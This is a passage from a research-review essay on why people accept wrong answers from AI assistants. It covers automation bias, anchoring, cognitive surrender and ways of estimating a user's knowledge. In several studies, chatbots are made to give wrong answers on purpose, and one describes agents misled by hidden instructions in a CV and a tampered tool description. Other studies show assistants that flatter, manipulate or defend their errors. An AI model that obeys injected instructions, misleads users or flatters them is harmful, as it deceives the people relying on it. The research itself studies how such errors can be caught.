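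In signal detection terms, knowledge of the subject should improve discrimination, because it makes wrong answers look different from right ones. General awareness of model errors mostly shifts acceptance bias, so the user rejects more answers, both wrong and right. Knowing how to check a claim can replace the user's own judgement entirely, but only if the user does the check.

### Knowing the subject

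*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) compared how 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions with help from an AI system and various explanations of its output. Explanations written by a language model raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the advice was bad. Medical students, who have clinical knowledge but little practice, deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

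Xu's explanation is that an expert can check the AI's reasoning against what they already know, while a less experienced user treats the reasoning as part of the evidence. Someone who has never examined a dangerous mole can read that an uneven border suggests one, but can't tell whether the border in the picture is uneven enough to matter. They can tell whether the AI's explanation is clear and coherent, but a wrong explanation may be both. The trade outlet Digital Health Insights describes an experiment at the MIT Media Lab in which people read medical answers without knowing whether a physician or an AI had written them. They preferred the AI's answers even when the AI was wrong, and found them more thorough and easier to understand, which are qualities a person can judge without knowing any medicine.

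The medical students' results make knowledge and practice the most likely explanation for the difference. But researchers can't randomly assign people to be doctors, so something other than knowledge could explain part of it. For example, physicians may take a diagnostic task more seriously.

Professionals can still be swayed by wrong answers, though. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose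 recommendations had no planted errors. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians given planted errors made the right first-choice diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

These scores average over all six cases, so the loss on the three flawed ones was probably about twice as large. But the trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group without advice, so the gap includes both the harm from the errors and the help that one group missed.

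Harm also depends on how often the AI is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists worked with and without an image model. The model's prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. The researchers counted 12 readings, about a tenth of those 120, as harm from adopting a wrong prediction. An image model's output may be easier to resist than a chatbot's prose.

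### Experts who check the result and trust the process

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied people who delegate work to AI agents, assistants that can also read files, search the web and operate other software. They recruited 303 people online, 39% of them IT and technical professionals, and gave each three of nine tasks. The tasks included choosing the best job candidate, scoring a patient's depression questionnaire and comparing ways to travel. They designed every task so that the agent would mislead its user. In the hiring task, a CV contained hidden instructions for the agent to inflate the candidate's qualifications. In the travel task, a tampered tool description made the agent add $10 to a competitor's fare.

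After finishing, participants said whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the output. Among those who had seen only a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% had noticed something, even counting "unsure" answers. Only 2.7% correctly described what had happened. Participants rated the depression questionnaire the most serious task, and 7.3% noticed something wrong with it.

People with advanced IT or coding expertise did slightly worse than the others (6.8% against 9.6%). Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox". They argue that experts use their knowledge to judge the quality of the agent's output but take for granted how the agent produced it. One participant left the logic to the AI and looked only for "simple syntax errors".

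The evidence that expertise makes people worse is weak. Li and colleagues report no significance test for this comparison. If each person contributed three tasks, the percentages correspond to 14 of 207 tasks for the experts and 33 of 342 for the rest, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in four. In a task about finding a software package, the rates were 0% for experts and 8.1% for others, but these probably represent no experts and three other people. The paper also gives different group sizes in its text and its tables. "Expert" meant a technical expert whatever the task, so a programmer counted as an expert even when scoring a depression questionnaire. The safer conclusion is that technical expertise gave no visible protection.

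This result seems to conflict with the physicians' resilience because the two tasks involved different kinds of error. A doctor looking at a photograph of a rash can see that the AI's diagnosis doesn't fit it. The programmers in the software task got instructions for adding a malicious package with a plausible name. Everything a programmer would normally judge could look fine, so catching the problem meant asking where the name had come from. An expert facing an error like this is in much the same position as a novice, who accepts a wrong answer because it conflicts with nothing they know. A user's professional status is therefore of limited use to a detector that has no information about where the assistant's error is likely to be.

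### Knowing how language models fail

AI literacy, meaning knowledge of language models' typical failures, such as made-up references or agreement with whatever the user says, could in principle let a user catch an error in a field he knows nothing about. All 44 physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course covering what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The planted errors still lowered their scores. Since everyone took the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

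*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* suggests that physicians who have taken such a course may still not recognise which recommendations are wrong. In this trial, 72 physicians with AI training could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a score and a coloured traffic light that the researchers derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). They saw the general accuracy figure and the case-by-case ratings together, so either could have produced the gain.

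Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, asked 34 people aged 18 to 29 about eleven short exchanges with an assistant. In each, participants saw a manipulative reply next to a neutral one and said whether either felt manipulative or deceptive. Thirty-one spotted unrequested product recommendations, but only 17 spotted excessive flattery. Participants had rated their own understanding of language models from 1 to 5, and these ratings had no clear or consistent association with how well they recognized manipulation. With so few people, 25 of whom chose 3 or 4, the study could easily have missed a moderate association.

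The interviews show more about what happens when people lack this knowledge. Some participants doubted themselves rather than the model. In one exchange, the assistant offered a flattering guess at the user's IQ. A participant who had rated her understanding at 1 said she would "immediately assume that the AI is right". Another, who had chosen 2, regarded a possibly biased suggestion as "objective fact". A third felt an unprompted personal question from the assistant had crossed a line but did not call it manipulative. Others attributed odd behaviour to how language models work.

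People like this may notice that something is off and blame their own ignorance. In a conversation, they could write "sorry, I must have misunderstood" right after a wrong answer. This would be a useful signal, because the user has partly noticed the error and is about to drop the objection. But polite people also write this when they really have misunderstood. Shi and colleagues also had no live conversations in which to look for the phrase, because they collected reactions to prepared exchanges.

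Experience of a particular failure seems to help more than a general sense of understanding AI. One participant recognised fabricated references at once because ChatGPT had often given her links that did not match their content, but she missed the flattery until the researchers explained it. In *Are You Sure?*, too, people who had, or might have had, a bad experience with AI noticed something wrong at a rate of 9.5%, compared with 5.0% for those who had not. Even the higher rate is low, and naturally observant people may both remember more AI failures and notice more attacks.

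Recognition was much more common in Shi and colleagues' interviews than in Li and colleagues' tasks, partly because the interviewees had help that ordinary users lack. They saw a manipulative reply beside a neutral one and heard the word "manipulative" in the question. One participant found it "heart-warming" when the assistant praised a user for stopping their medication. After reading the more careful reply, she began to wonder whether the decision was wrong.

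### Knowing how to check a claim

Checking should work for anyone who can find a reliable source and understand it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology first answered 16 questions each on their own. They then saw an AI system's answers with the sources it cited, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

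The physicians switched to the AI's answer 64.3% of the time when they had been wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they had been right and it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of about 0.7, compared with roughly 0.4 in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, so the physicians distinguished good advice from bad better than most people in such studies, though far from perfectly.

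The results look quite different once they are split by what the physicians made of the sources.

| Physician's judgement of the sources | Switched to a right AI answer | Gave up a right answer for a wrong AI answer | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None supports the AI's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 1.0 | +0.9 |
| At least one supports it | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) | 0.3 | −0.6 |

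A citation that seemed to support the AI made physicians far more willing to accept its answer, right or wrong. If anything, they got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the counts for wrong answers are too small to be sure. Giving weight to the sources was reasonable, because the system was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found support and on 65.8% of the others. But when a passage seemed to back a wrong answer, checking it made physicians more likely to accept the error. The assistant had chosen the passage, so reading it was a much weaker test than looking the question up independently.

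The researchers did not assign the support at random, and a physician who already found the answer convincing may have read the source more generously. They told physicians to judge the sources separately from the answer, and repeated this above every rating, but people can't always separate the two.

Even users who know how to check an answer may not do so. The physicians in the Pakistani trial could use conventional diagnostic resources as well as ChatGPT, but they still missed errors. In *Are You Sure?*, 76% of participants said beforehand that they often check AI output. They noticed attacks at about the same rate as the other participants (8.3% versus 8.2%).

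This probably depends partly on how much work it takes to check the output. Another group in the same study saw an alert that interrupted them whenever the output was suspicious. The share of users who noticed the problem rose from 6.3% to 40% for a cover letter with an odd spelling, and from 9.8% to 50% for a web search with made-up citations. It rose only from 7.9% to 15% for the travel comparison, where users had to work out that one fare was wrong. The alert group had about 20 people per task, so 15% is about three people. Still, the pattern makes sense, because an alert is of little use to someone who can't easily check the output.

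### Estimating knowledge from a conversation

An assistant can't test every user's knowledge, but users reveal some of what they know by how they ask questions. The simplest clue is vocabulary. A user who writes "lump sum" and "marginal rate" probably knows more about pension tax than one who writes "my pension money".

A question's precision is often a better clue to what the user knows than its vocabulary. Suppose a user asks, "Does an early withdrawal count as income in the year I request it or the year I receive it?" The user uses plain words but evidently knows that the money counts as income, and would probably notice if the assistant replied that the withdrawal was tax-free.

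Errors in the premises of a user's question are the most direct clue, because they can concern the same claim the assistant is about to get wrong. Someone who writes "I've already paid tax on my contributions, so this won't count as income, right?" has shown where he could be misled, since a wrong yes would confirm his mistake.

Knowledge tracing is a standard way for tutoring software to combine such observations. The software keeps a probability that the learner has mastered a skill and updates it after each response. The classic version, which Corbett and Anderson introduced in the 1990s, allows for slips, when someone who has the skill makes an error, and for lucky guesses, when someone without it gets the answer right.

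Suppose the system starts with a probability of 0.5 that the man understands how the tax office treats early withdrawals. Assume that people who understand this make an error in 10% of their remarks on it, and people who don't make one in 80%. The man then writes the sentence with the false premise. By Bayes' rule:

chance that he understands = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.05 / 0.45 ≈ 0.11

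The method then adds the chance that he learned the rule from the exchange. If that chance is 10%, the new estimate is 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.1, or about 0.20. A correct remark in his next message would raise it to 0.18 / 0.34, or about 0.53, before any further learning. A single remark can therefore change the estimate a lot, and the result depends heavily on the assumed rates of slips and guesses. Tutoring software can estimate those rates from thousands of pupils who answer the same exercises, whereas an assistant's users all ask different things.

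Researchers have begun to apply knowledge tracing to free conversation. Scarlatos, Baker and Lan, in *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs* (2024), had a language model identify the skills involved in each turn and judge whether the student's replies were correct. A tracing method built on a language model then predicted the correctness of students' replies better than older methods did on two sets of tutoring dialogues. This result is encouraging for tutoring, but it doesn't show that the method could predict whether an adult will believe a wrong answer about tax.

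The biggest obstacle is that a tutor normally knows the right answer, while an assistant may be wrong. An assistant that wrongly treats early withdrawals as tax-free would mark "I think they count as income" as an error. Its estimate of that user's knowledge would fall from 0.5 to 0.11, even though he could catch the mistake. The marking therefore has to rely on a source that doesn't share the assistant's errors, such as the tax office's own text. But a system that could consult that text reliably could also correct its answer, so it would have less need to predict who might believe a wrong one.

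Users also pick up the assistant's words. After reading three paragraphs about "taxable events", a novice may use the phrase in his next message, and a naive tracer would count that as knowledge. The learning step makes this worse, because it assumes that the exchange can only teach the user something true. The user's first message, and any later terms that the assistant hasn't already used, are therefore better evidence of what he knows than terms he could have picked up from the assistant.

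### Casual experts, pasted text and second languages

Technical terms are easy to count, but they can quickly become a poor sign of knowledge, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that 30% of users understand pension tax, and that 60% of these use a technical term in their first message, compared with 10% of everyone else. A technical term then raises the chance that a user understands pension tax from 0.30 to 0.72. But many people paste a paragraph from their provider's letter and ask what it means. If that raises the share of novices whose message contains a technical term to 40%, the term raises the chance only to 0.39. The system would do better to set the pasted text aside and read what the user typed around it, because a question like "What does this mean for me?" is better evidence of the user's knowledge than the letter is.

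An expert writing casually causes the opposite error. An accountant on a train might type "early pension cash, taxed this yr or next?" With the first set of numbers, the lack of a technical term lowers her estimated chance of understanding to 0.16. Yet she has asked the same precise question as before, and she would notice a wrong "tax-free" immediately. A system could rate her correctly by judging the content of her question instead of its style.

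The system may mistake a second-language speaker's weak English for weak knowledge. "I take pension money before the age, it goes to my income this year?" has faulty grammar and no official terms, but it is a good question. This mistake could do real damage, since some models already give less accurate answers to users who seem less educated. The user may also know how his home country taxes pensions but be wrong about the country he lives in now. A precise, expert-sounding question from him would then wrongly suggest that he could catch an error.

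A developer could test for all these mistakes by rewriting users' messages in one plain style, without changing what they ask or assume, and running the estimate again. If the accountant's or the second-language speaker's score rises, the system was scoring style. Researchers would have to give people a short quiz on the topic, collect their questions, and then show them right and wrong answers at random to find out whether the estimate predicts who will be misled. A useful estimate would match the quiz scores and predict who accepts the wrong answers more accurately than the users' initial confidence does.

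## Susceptibility to automation bias and anchoring

How well a user understands pension tax does little to predict how he will handle a wrong answer about car insurance. A general tendency to go along with machines, or with the first number that comes up, would be more useful to a detector because it would apply to every subject. An assistant could estimate it once and reuse the estimate in every later conversation. That only works if the differences between people are steady, and large compared with the effects of haste, rewards and the assistant's manner.

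### The "cognitive surrender" experiments

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (January 2026), Shaw and Nave report three experiments on cognitive surrender, their term for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with offloading, where someone hands one step to a tool, such as a calculator, but keeps thinking about the problem.

Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot (GPT-4o) inside the survey as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others,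 at random, with a short, confident explanation either way. The three experiments together covered 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, where a trial is one person's attempt at one question.

In the first experiment, run in a laboratory with 359 people, the 121 without a chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was not, including trials on which they never opened it. Shaw and Nave report these differences from the group without a chatbot as +25 and −15 percentage points, although the second is 14.3 when calculated from the accuracies. The difference between 71.0% and 31.5% gives a Cohen's h, a standardised measure of the gap between two percentages, of 0.81, and 0.8 conventionally counts as large. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers than people without it (77% against 65%), even though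 about half of what it told them was wrong.

Participants opened the chatbot on just over half of the trials. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Their discrimination (d′) was therefore 1.45 − 0.83, or about 0.6, and their acceptance bias (c) was about −1.1, close to the values for the invented user B in the first section. They accepted most answers and were only slightly better than chance at telling right ones from wrong ones.

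Both rates pool everyone who consulted the chatbot, so neither describes any one person. A group with a few careful checkers and many people who accept everything could produce the same averages as a group of moderately trusting people. The rates also leave out trials on which people didn't consult the chatbot. People had less reason to consult it when they had already worked out the answer, so the rates probably describe people when they were least sure.

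The 79.8% also overstates the damage, because many people would have given the chatbot's wrong answer anyway. Compared with having no chatbot, a faulty one lowered accuracy by 14.3 points over all trials. People consulted it on 52.8% of trials, so if an unopened chatbot has no effect, the faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by roughly 27 points on the trials where they consulted it. The second experiment supports that assumption, since people who used the chatbot at most once did about as well as people without one. So the chatbot caused perhaps 27 of every 80 wrong answers that people took from it.

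### What a half-wrong chatbot does to the result

Shaw and Nave say themselves that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a system with a better record than one's own can be the best policy. Their figures bear this out. If the chatbot is right with probability p, having access to it changes accuracy by about

25.2p − 14.3(1 − p)

percentage points, which is a gain whenever p is above 0.36. Even with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, people who had one got about 5 more questions in 100 right than people who did not. With the same habits and an assistant that is right 95 times in 100, the gain would be about 23.

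The participants' acceptance bias can be judged in a similar way. For a d′ of 0.6, and if both kinds of mistake cost the same, a c of −1.1 is the best setting for an assistant that is right about 67% of the time. The participants were therefore too accepting for the chatbot they had, for which the best c is 0. For a chatbot that is right nine times in ten, they would have been too suspicious. They had no good way of knowing which kind they were dealing with. (The comparison is rough, because people who rejected a wrong answer still had to find the right one, and some didn't.)

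Whether people would follow wrong answers as often if errors were rarer probably depends on whether they find out about the errors. Jones and colleagues saw no effect of the adviser's record when participants got no feedback, so the 80% might well carry over to a better assistant. But the record mattered a great deal when participants did get feedback. In the team's fourth experiment, GPT-5 argued against answers that people had given with about 90% confidence. It changed their minds 90% of the time if it had been right on all four earlier questions, and 55% of the time if it had been right on two. If users learn the record, a laboratory chatbot that is wrong half the time may therefore make them warier than a real one would, and the experiment would understate how readily they accept a rare error.

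Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, used an assistant that was wrong almost every time. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a repeat with AI answers written in advance, the rates were 44% and 3%. When the AI's answer appeared without being requested, people declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without AI. In another experiment, which also measured confidence, people without AI had an average confidence of 30 out of 100 and got 28% of the questions right, while people with AI had an average confidence of 76 and got 10% right.

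The drop in "I don't know" could be sensible delegation to a tool that participants expected to be reliable. Marcoccia and colleagues rule this out because the advice was usually wrong, but participants could not know that the researchers had picked questions this model would fail. Someone whose assistant is usually right about films could reasonably expect the same here. None of the five experiments included a mostly accurate assistant, so they can't show how much of the deference was excessive. They do show that admissions of ignorance, which would be a very useful signal, nearly disappear once an answer is available.

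### Are some people more prone?

After answering the questions, Shaw and Nave's participants completed a three-item scale of trust in AI and a five-item scale of need for cognition. They also took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The table shows the results associated with scoring one standard deviation higher on each measure, pooled across all three experiments, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

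| One standard deviation more of | Multiplies the effect of the chatbot's accuracy by | Multiplies the odds of giving in to a wrong answer by |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 2.81 (2.36 to 3.34) | 4.36 (2.95 to 6.46) |
| Need for cognition | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 0.46 (0.33 to 0.64) |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.69 (0.57 to 0.83) | 0.37 (0.26 to 0.51) |

As a baseline for the middle column, users' overall odds of answering correctly were about 16 times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. That ratio rises to about 45 when trust is one standard deviation higher, and falls to about 13 when need for cognition is one standard deviation higher.

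The last column covers only trials in which people consulted a chatbot that was wrong. They adopted its answer 73.2% of the time, overrode it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and overrode it but still answered incorrectly the rest of the time. The odds compare the first outcome with the second. Counting only those two outcomes, a person who would otherwise adopt the chatbot's answer 79% of the time would adopt it about 94% of the time with one standard deviation more trust, and about 63% of the time with one standard deviation more need for cognition.

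These differences are large for such short questionnaires, but the timing weakens the evidence for trust as a predictor. People rated their trust in AI after up to seven questions with a chatbot, so those who had relied on it and been satisfied might have rated AI as more trustworthy for that reason. Measuring trust a week earlier would be a fairer test.

Trust also seems to affect acceptance bias but not discrimination. In the second experiment, people with more trust followed the chatbot's answers more often, counting right and wrong answers together. With an assistant that is usually right, this would help them more often than it hurt them. A high trust score therefore identifies people who will probably accept wrong answers but also right ones, and a detector that warned them every time would mostly interrupt them when the answer was right.

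The evidence on need for cognition is less consistent than the pooled figures suggest. In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition opened the chatbot less often and did better when it was faulty. But among people who had consulted it, need for cognition did not reliably predict whether they followed its answer, either in that experiment (odds ratio 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.36 to 1.51) or in the second (p = 0.16). Part of the protection may come from trying the problem alone, which does little for people who have already asked the chatbot.

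Fluid intelligence raises a different problem because the task was itself a reasoning test. People who reason well can more often work out the right answer and see that the chatbot's is wrong. That advantage is closer to knowing the subject than to a general resistance to being swayed by machines. It might be much smaller for questions that can't be answered by reasoning alone, such as what a country's tax rule is.

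Jones and colleagues found weaker associations in a task that involved more argument. After their conversations in the first three experiments, participants completed a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on need for cognition were 3.9 percentage points less likely to be persuaded. After correction for multiple comparisons, this association narrowly missed the significance threshold, but the association between need for cognition and changes in confidence passed it. None of the other nine subscales had an association that survived correction. People who rated themselves as experts in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade.

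Someone one standard deviation above the average in need for cognition would thus be about 8 percentage points less likely to be persuaded than someone one standard deviation below it. In the same project, the adviser's record, when participants could see it, changed the persuasion rate by 46 points among people who started out confident and right, so a detector based only on the user's personality would miss most of what affects persuasion.

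The best-known questionnaire on complacency about machines is the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale, which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published in 1993. It asks people's opinions of everyday automation, such as cash machines. It measures an attitude that people formed towards devices that do the same thing every time, so it would need testing against actual chatbot errors before anyone relied on it here. A short scale also measures its trait with a good deal of error, which limits how well it can predict anything.

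### Time pressure, money and feedback

Shaw and Nave's second and third experiments varied the working conditions instead of comparing people. The 485 participants in the second experiment had either unlimited time or 30 seconds per question. The 450 participants in the third either worked as before or earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every question whether their answer was right. The published follow rates give these values of d′ and c.

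| Condition | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.6 | −1.1 |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Experiment 3, no incentive or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.3 | −1.0 |
| Experiment 3, incentive and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.2 | −0.8 |

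In these figures, people under a time limit followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as people without one and followed its right answers less often, although time limits are often expected to make people rely more on automation. The difference between the change for wrong answers and the change for right answers was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), and some people may have run out of time before typing the answer. The time limit lowered accuracy by about 14 points without the chatbot and 13 points with it.

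Time pressure seems to have reduced people's ability to replace a wrong answer with the right one. In the pooled data, people who consulted a faulty chatbot under time pressure overrode it and answered correctly 6.2% of the time, about 12 percentage points less than usual. They overrode it but still answered incorrectly 13.8% of the time, about 8 points more than usual. Shaw and Nave report that time pressure more than tripled the odds of surrender (odds ratio 3.19, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 9.88). But those odds compare surrender with successful overrides, and they rose largely because successful overrides became rare.

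In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of time pressure on professionals doing their own work. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate in view. In each session, half of the images had a time limit. The experts did better overall with the AI, but in about 7% of cases an expert whose first estimate had been correct gave an incorrect one after inaccurate advice from the AI. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger.

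Some of that 7% may have nothing to do with the AI, because experts don't always give the same estimate when they see an image again two weeks later, and nobody in the experiment estimated twice without help. The AI also gave only a single number for an image, with no prose to persuade anyone. Rosbach and colleagues note that some earlier experiments found more reliance on automation under time pressure and others found less, so a user being in a hurry is a weaker warning sign than it might seem.

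Combining money with feedback had a much clearer effect, raising d′ from 0.3 to 1.2 while c barely changed. People followed the chatbot's right answers slightly more often and its wrong ones much less often, so they had not simply become more suspicious of it in general. Their accuracy when the chatbot was wrong rose from 30.7% to 45.5%. People still followed more than half of the wrong answers, but no other condition in these experiments improved discrimination nearly as much.

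Because the same people got both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't show which helped. Marcoccia and colleagues varied only the money. Their participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and kept their money if they declined to answer. In one experiment, people with this incentive asked the AI about 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got 16% right instead of 11%. Money alone therefore helped, but by less than the 15-point improvement that Shaw and Nave saw. The comparison is imperfect because anyone can solve a bat-and-ball problem with enough effort, but effort won't help people recall the colour of a uniform in a film they haven't seen. Feedback may still have mattered more than money, since it strongly affected the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues even though those students earned nothing for being right.

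Most people who use an assistant at home have something at stake and don't find out quickly whether its answers are right, like the man with the pension, who had to wait for his tax bill.

### Measuring an anchor's pull

Researchers often measure anchoring by giving one group a high number and another a low one, then comparing their estimates. Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced the standard score in 1995:

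anchoring index = (typical estimate after the high anchor − typical estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and an index of 1 means estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. For the wheel-of-fortune experiment, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36.

The same test would work with an assistant. Suppose it tells half of its users that a pension provider charges 100 for an early withdrawal and the other half that it charges 300. If the two groups then estimate 140 and 220, the index is 80/200, or 0.4. Part of that would be reasonable use of advice and part would be anchoring. Researchers could help separate the two by showing each figure to another group and saying that a computer had drawn it at random. The index for these two new groups would measure anchoring in the strict sense, and any excess among the assistant's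 users would reflect their belief in the assistant.

In a second test, half of the users write down their own estimate before they see the assistant's, and the other half see the assistant's first. If both groups are shown the same figure and the second group ends up closer to it, the order affected their final estimates. Seeing the figure early may have replaced the second group's own thinking, or the first group may have been defending what they had already written. The final estimates alone won't distinguish these explanations.

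Rosbach and colleagues estimated that the AI's figure influenced pathologists' final estimates nearly as much as their own figures from two weeks earlier, and that it had more influence under time pressure. Pathologists relied on the AI less if they were more experienced or had been surer of their unaided estimates. The researchers interpret the AI's influence as confirming anchoring, but sensible averaging would produce the same pattern. Two sources that are about equally accurate deserve about equal weight, and the AI did improve the pathologists' overall performance. To show a bias, the researchers would need to compare the weight the pathologists gave the AI with the weight its accuracy justified.

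Recent work has also tested language models for anchoring. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) reports that a number in the prompt can shift the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, but does not claim that the mechanism is the same as in people. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes a test of nine models that varies the prompts, questions, distances between anchors, ways of presenting the anchor and rules for discarding outliers. These choices yield 2,430 versions of nominally the same experiment. The purpose was to show how a researcher's choices can lead to different conclusions.

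Neither test involved people being misled by a chatbot, but anchoring in models could affect users indirectly. A user who writes "I think the fee is about 100, is that right?" may pull the assistant's estimate towards 100 and take the close match as independent confirmation. The formula for how much weight advice deserves assumes the user's and the assistant's errors are independent. If the user's guess influenced the assistant's answer, that answer deserves less weight than the assistant's usual accuracy would justify.

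The index above can't measure how easily a particular person is anchored, because it compares groups and each person sees only one anchor per question. A researcher can instead score a single answer against the typical answer people give without an anchor. If the typical answer is 150 and someone shown an anchor of 300 says 210, their answer is 60 points closer to the anchor out of a possible 150, which gives a score of 0.4. But that person might have said 210 without the anchor. This noise averages out only over many questions, so a detector would need a person's scores on many questions, with high anchors on some and low anchors on others.

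Even a precise anchoring score might not reflect a lasting trait. Anchoring is among the most widely replicated effects in research on human judgement, so we know it affects most groups, but this doesn't establish that some people are always more anchored than others. If nearly everyone shifts their answers towards the anchor by a similar amount, the small differences that remain may depend on who happens to know the answer to which question. Researchers could test this by scoring the same people on two different sets of questions a few weeks apart and checking whether those who shifted most the first time also shifted most the second. They would also have to present the anchors in more than one way, since a score that holds for only one wording would be of little use for predicting how someone responds in an ordinary conversation. Without such a test, a detector that labelled a user "easily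 anchored" could mostly be picking up which questions the user happened to ask.

### The machine or its manner

Whether an answer comes from a machine may not matter much in conversation, although automation bias is supposed to depend on it. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, some participants got advice from GPT-5 and others from another participant, both labelled only "an advisor". The AI persuaded people in 83% of conversations and the human advisors in 65%, but the AI's messages were about four times as long and contained far more mathematics, so the advice itself may explain the difference. Among people who had talked to a human, about half thought they had been talking to an AI. They were persuaded at a similar rate to the rest (51% and 47%, a difference well within chance).

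If an answer's manner matters more than its source, a friendlier chatbot could make the same user easier to mislead. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), a Penn State University article, describes a test of this by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. The 477 participants believed they were trying out a new health assistant. Each chose a question from a list and got a wrong answer in a more or less conversational style. One answer claimed that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Participants who got the more conversational version found the information more credible.

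Liao and Sundar explain this by what they call the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines lack human intuition and judgement. A chatty reply weakens that assumption and makes the user somewhat less sceptical. This differs from the usual account of automation bias, in which people trust a machine because they think it is more objective than a person. Both could happen in one conversation. The pension answer might seem authoritative because a computer produced it and considerate because it addressed the man's own situation.

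The researchers also varied the help participants had in checking the answer. Some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Some had to click a button to verify it before continuing, others could click one if they wished, and the rest had no such option. Trust fell only among people who clicked, not among those who saw only the icon. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked.

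The people who chose to click may already have been more doubtful, so the click may partly reflect scepticism rather than cause it. The group that had to click avoids this problem, but McVerry doesn't report its results separately or say how large any of the effects were. All the answers in the experiment were wrong, so lower trust always counted as an improvement. An experiment that included right answers would show whether verification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones or only makes them more suspicious of both.

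## Behaviour on the screen: copying, reading and checking

Researchers can record clicks on a verification button without asking the user anything. A browser can also record copying, scrolling, typing, deleting and pausing while the user is still deciding what to do with an answer. The man with the pension might have scrolled straight to the "yes", copied it into a message to his wife and closed the page within twenty seconds. He might have done the same after a right answer, or because he was in a hurry, so these actions alone don't show that he was careless.

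### Three tasks with planted errors

Liu and colleagues looked for behaviour that goes with accepting errors. They recruited 77 people, with an average age of 22, through two universities. Participants worked on their own computers, with the task in one half of the screen and a chatbot based on GPT-4 in the other. The researchers limited each task to 15 minutes so that people would need the chatbot's help to finish. They also told participants to use the chatbot and take the work seriously, and warned that their pay might be reduced if they didn't.

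In the quiz, participants ranked 15 items by how much they would help someone survive on the moon or in a desert. They did one ranking with the chatbot and one without. The chatbot recommended a ranking that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. For the moon, it put matches third, although experts put them last because nothing burns there. In the second task, participants summarised a 700-word article about sneezing, and the chatbot got eleven details wrong. In the third, they planned a trip to Copenhagen with a chatbot that could offer twenty false details, such as wrong admission prices. Participants could look things up on the web only in the trip task. If anyone questioned an error, the chatbot defended it.

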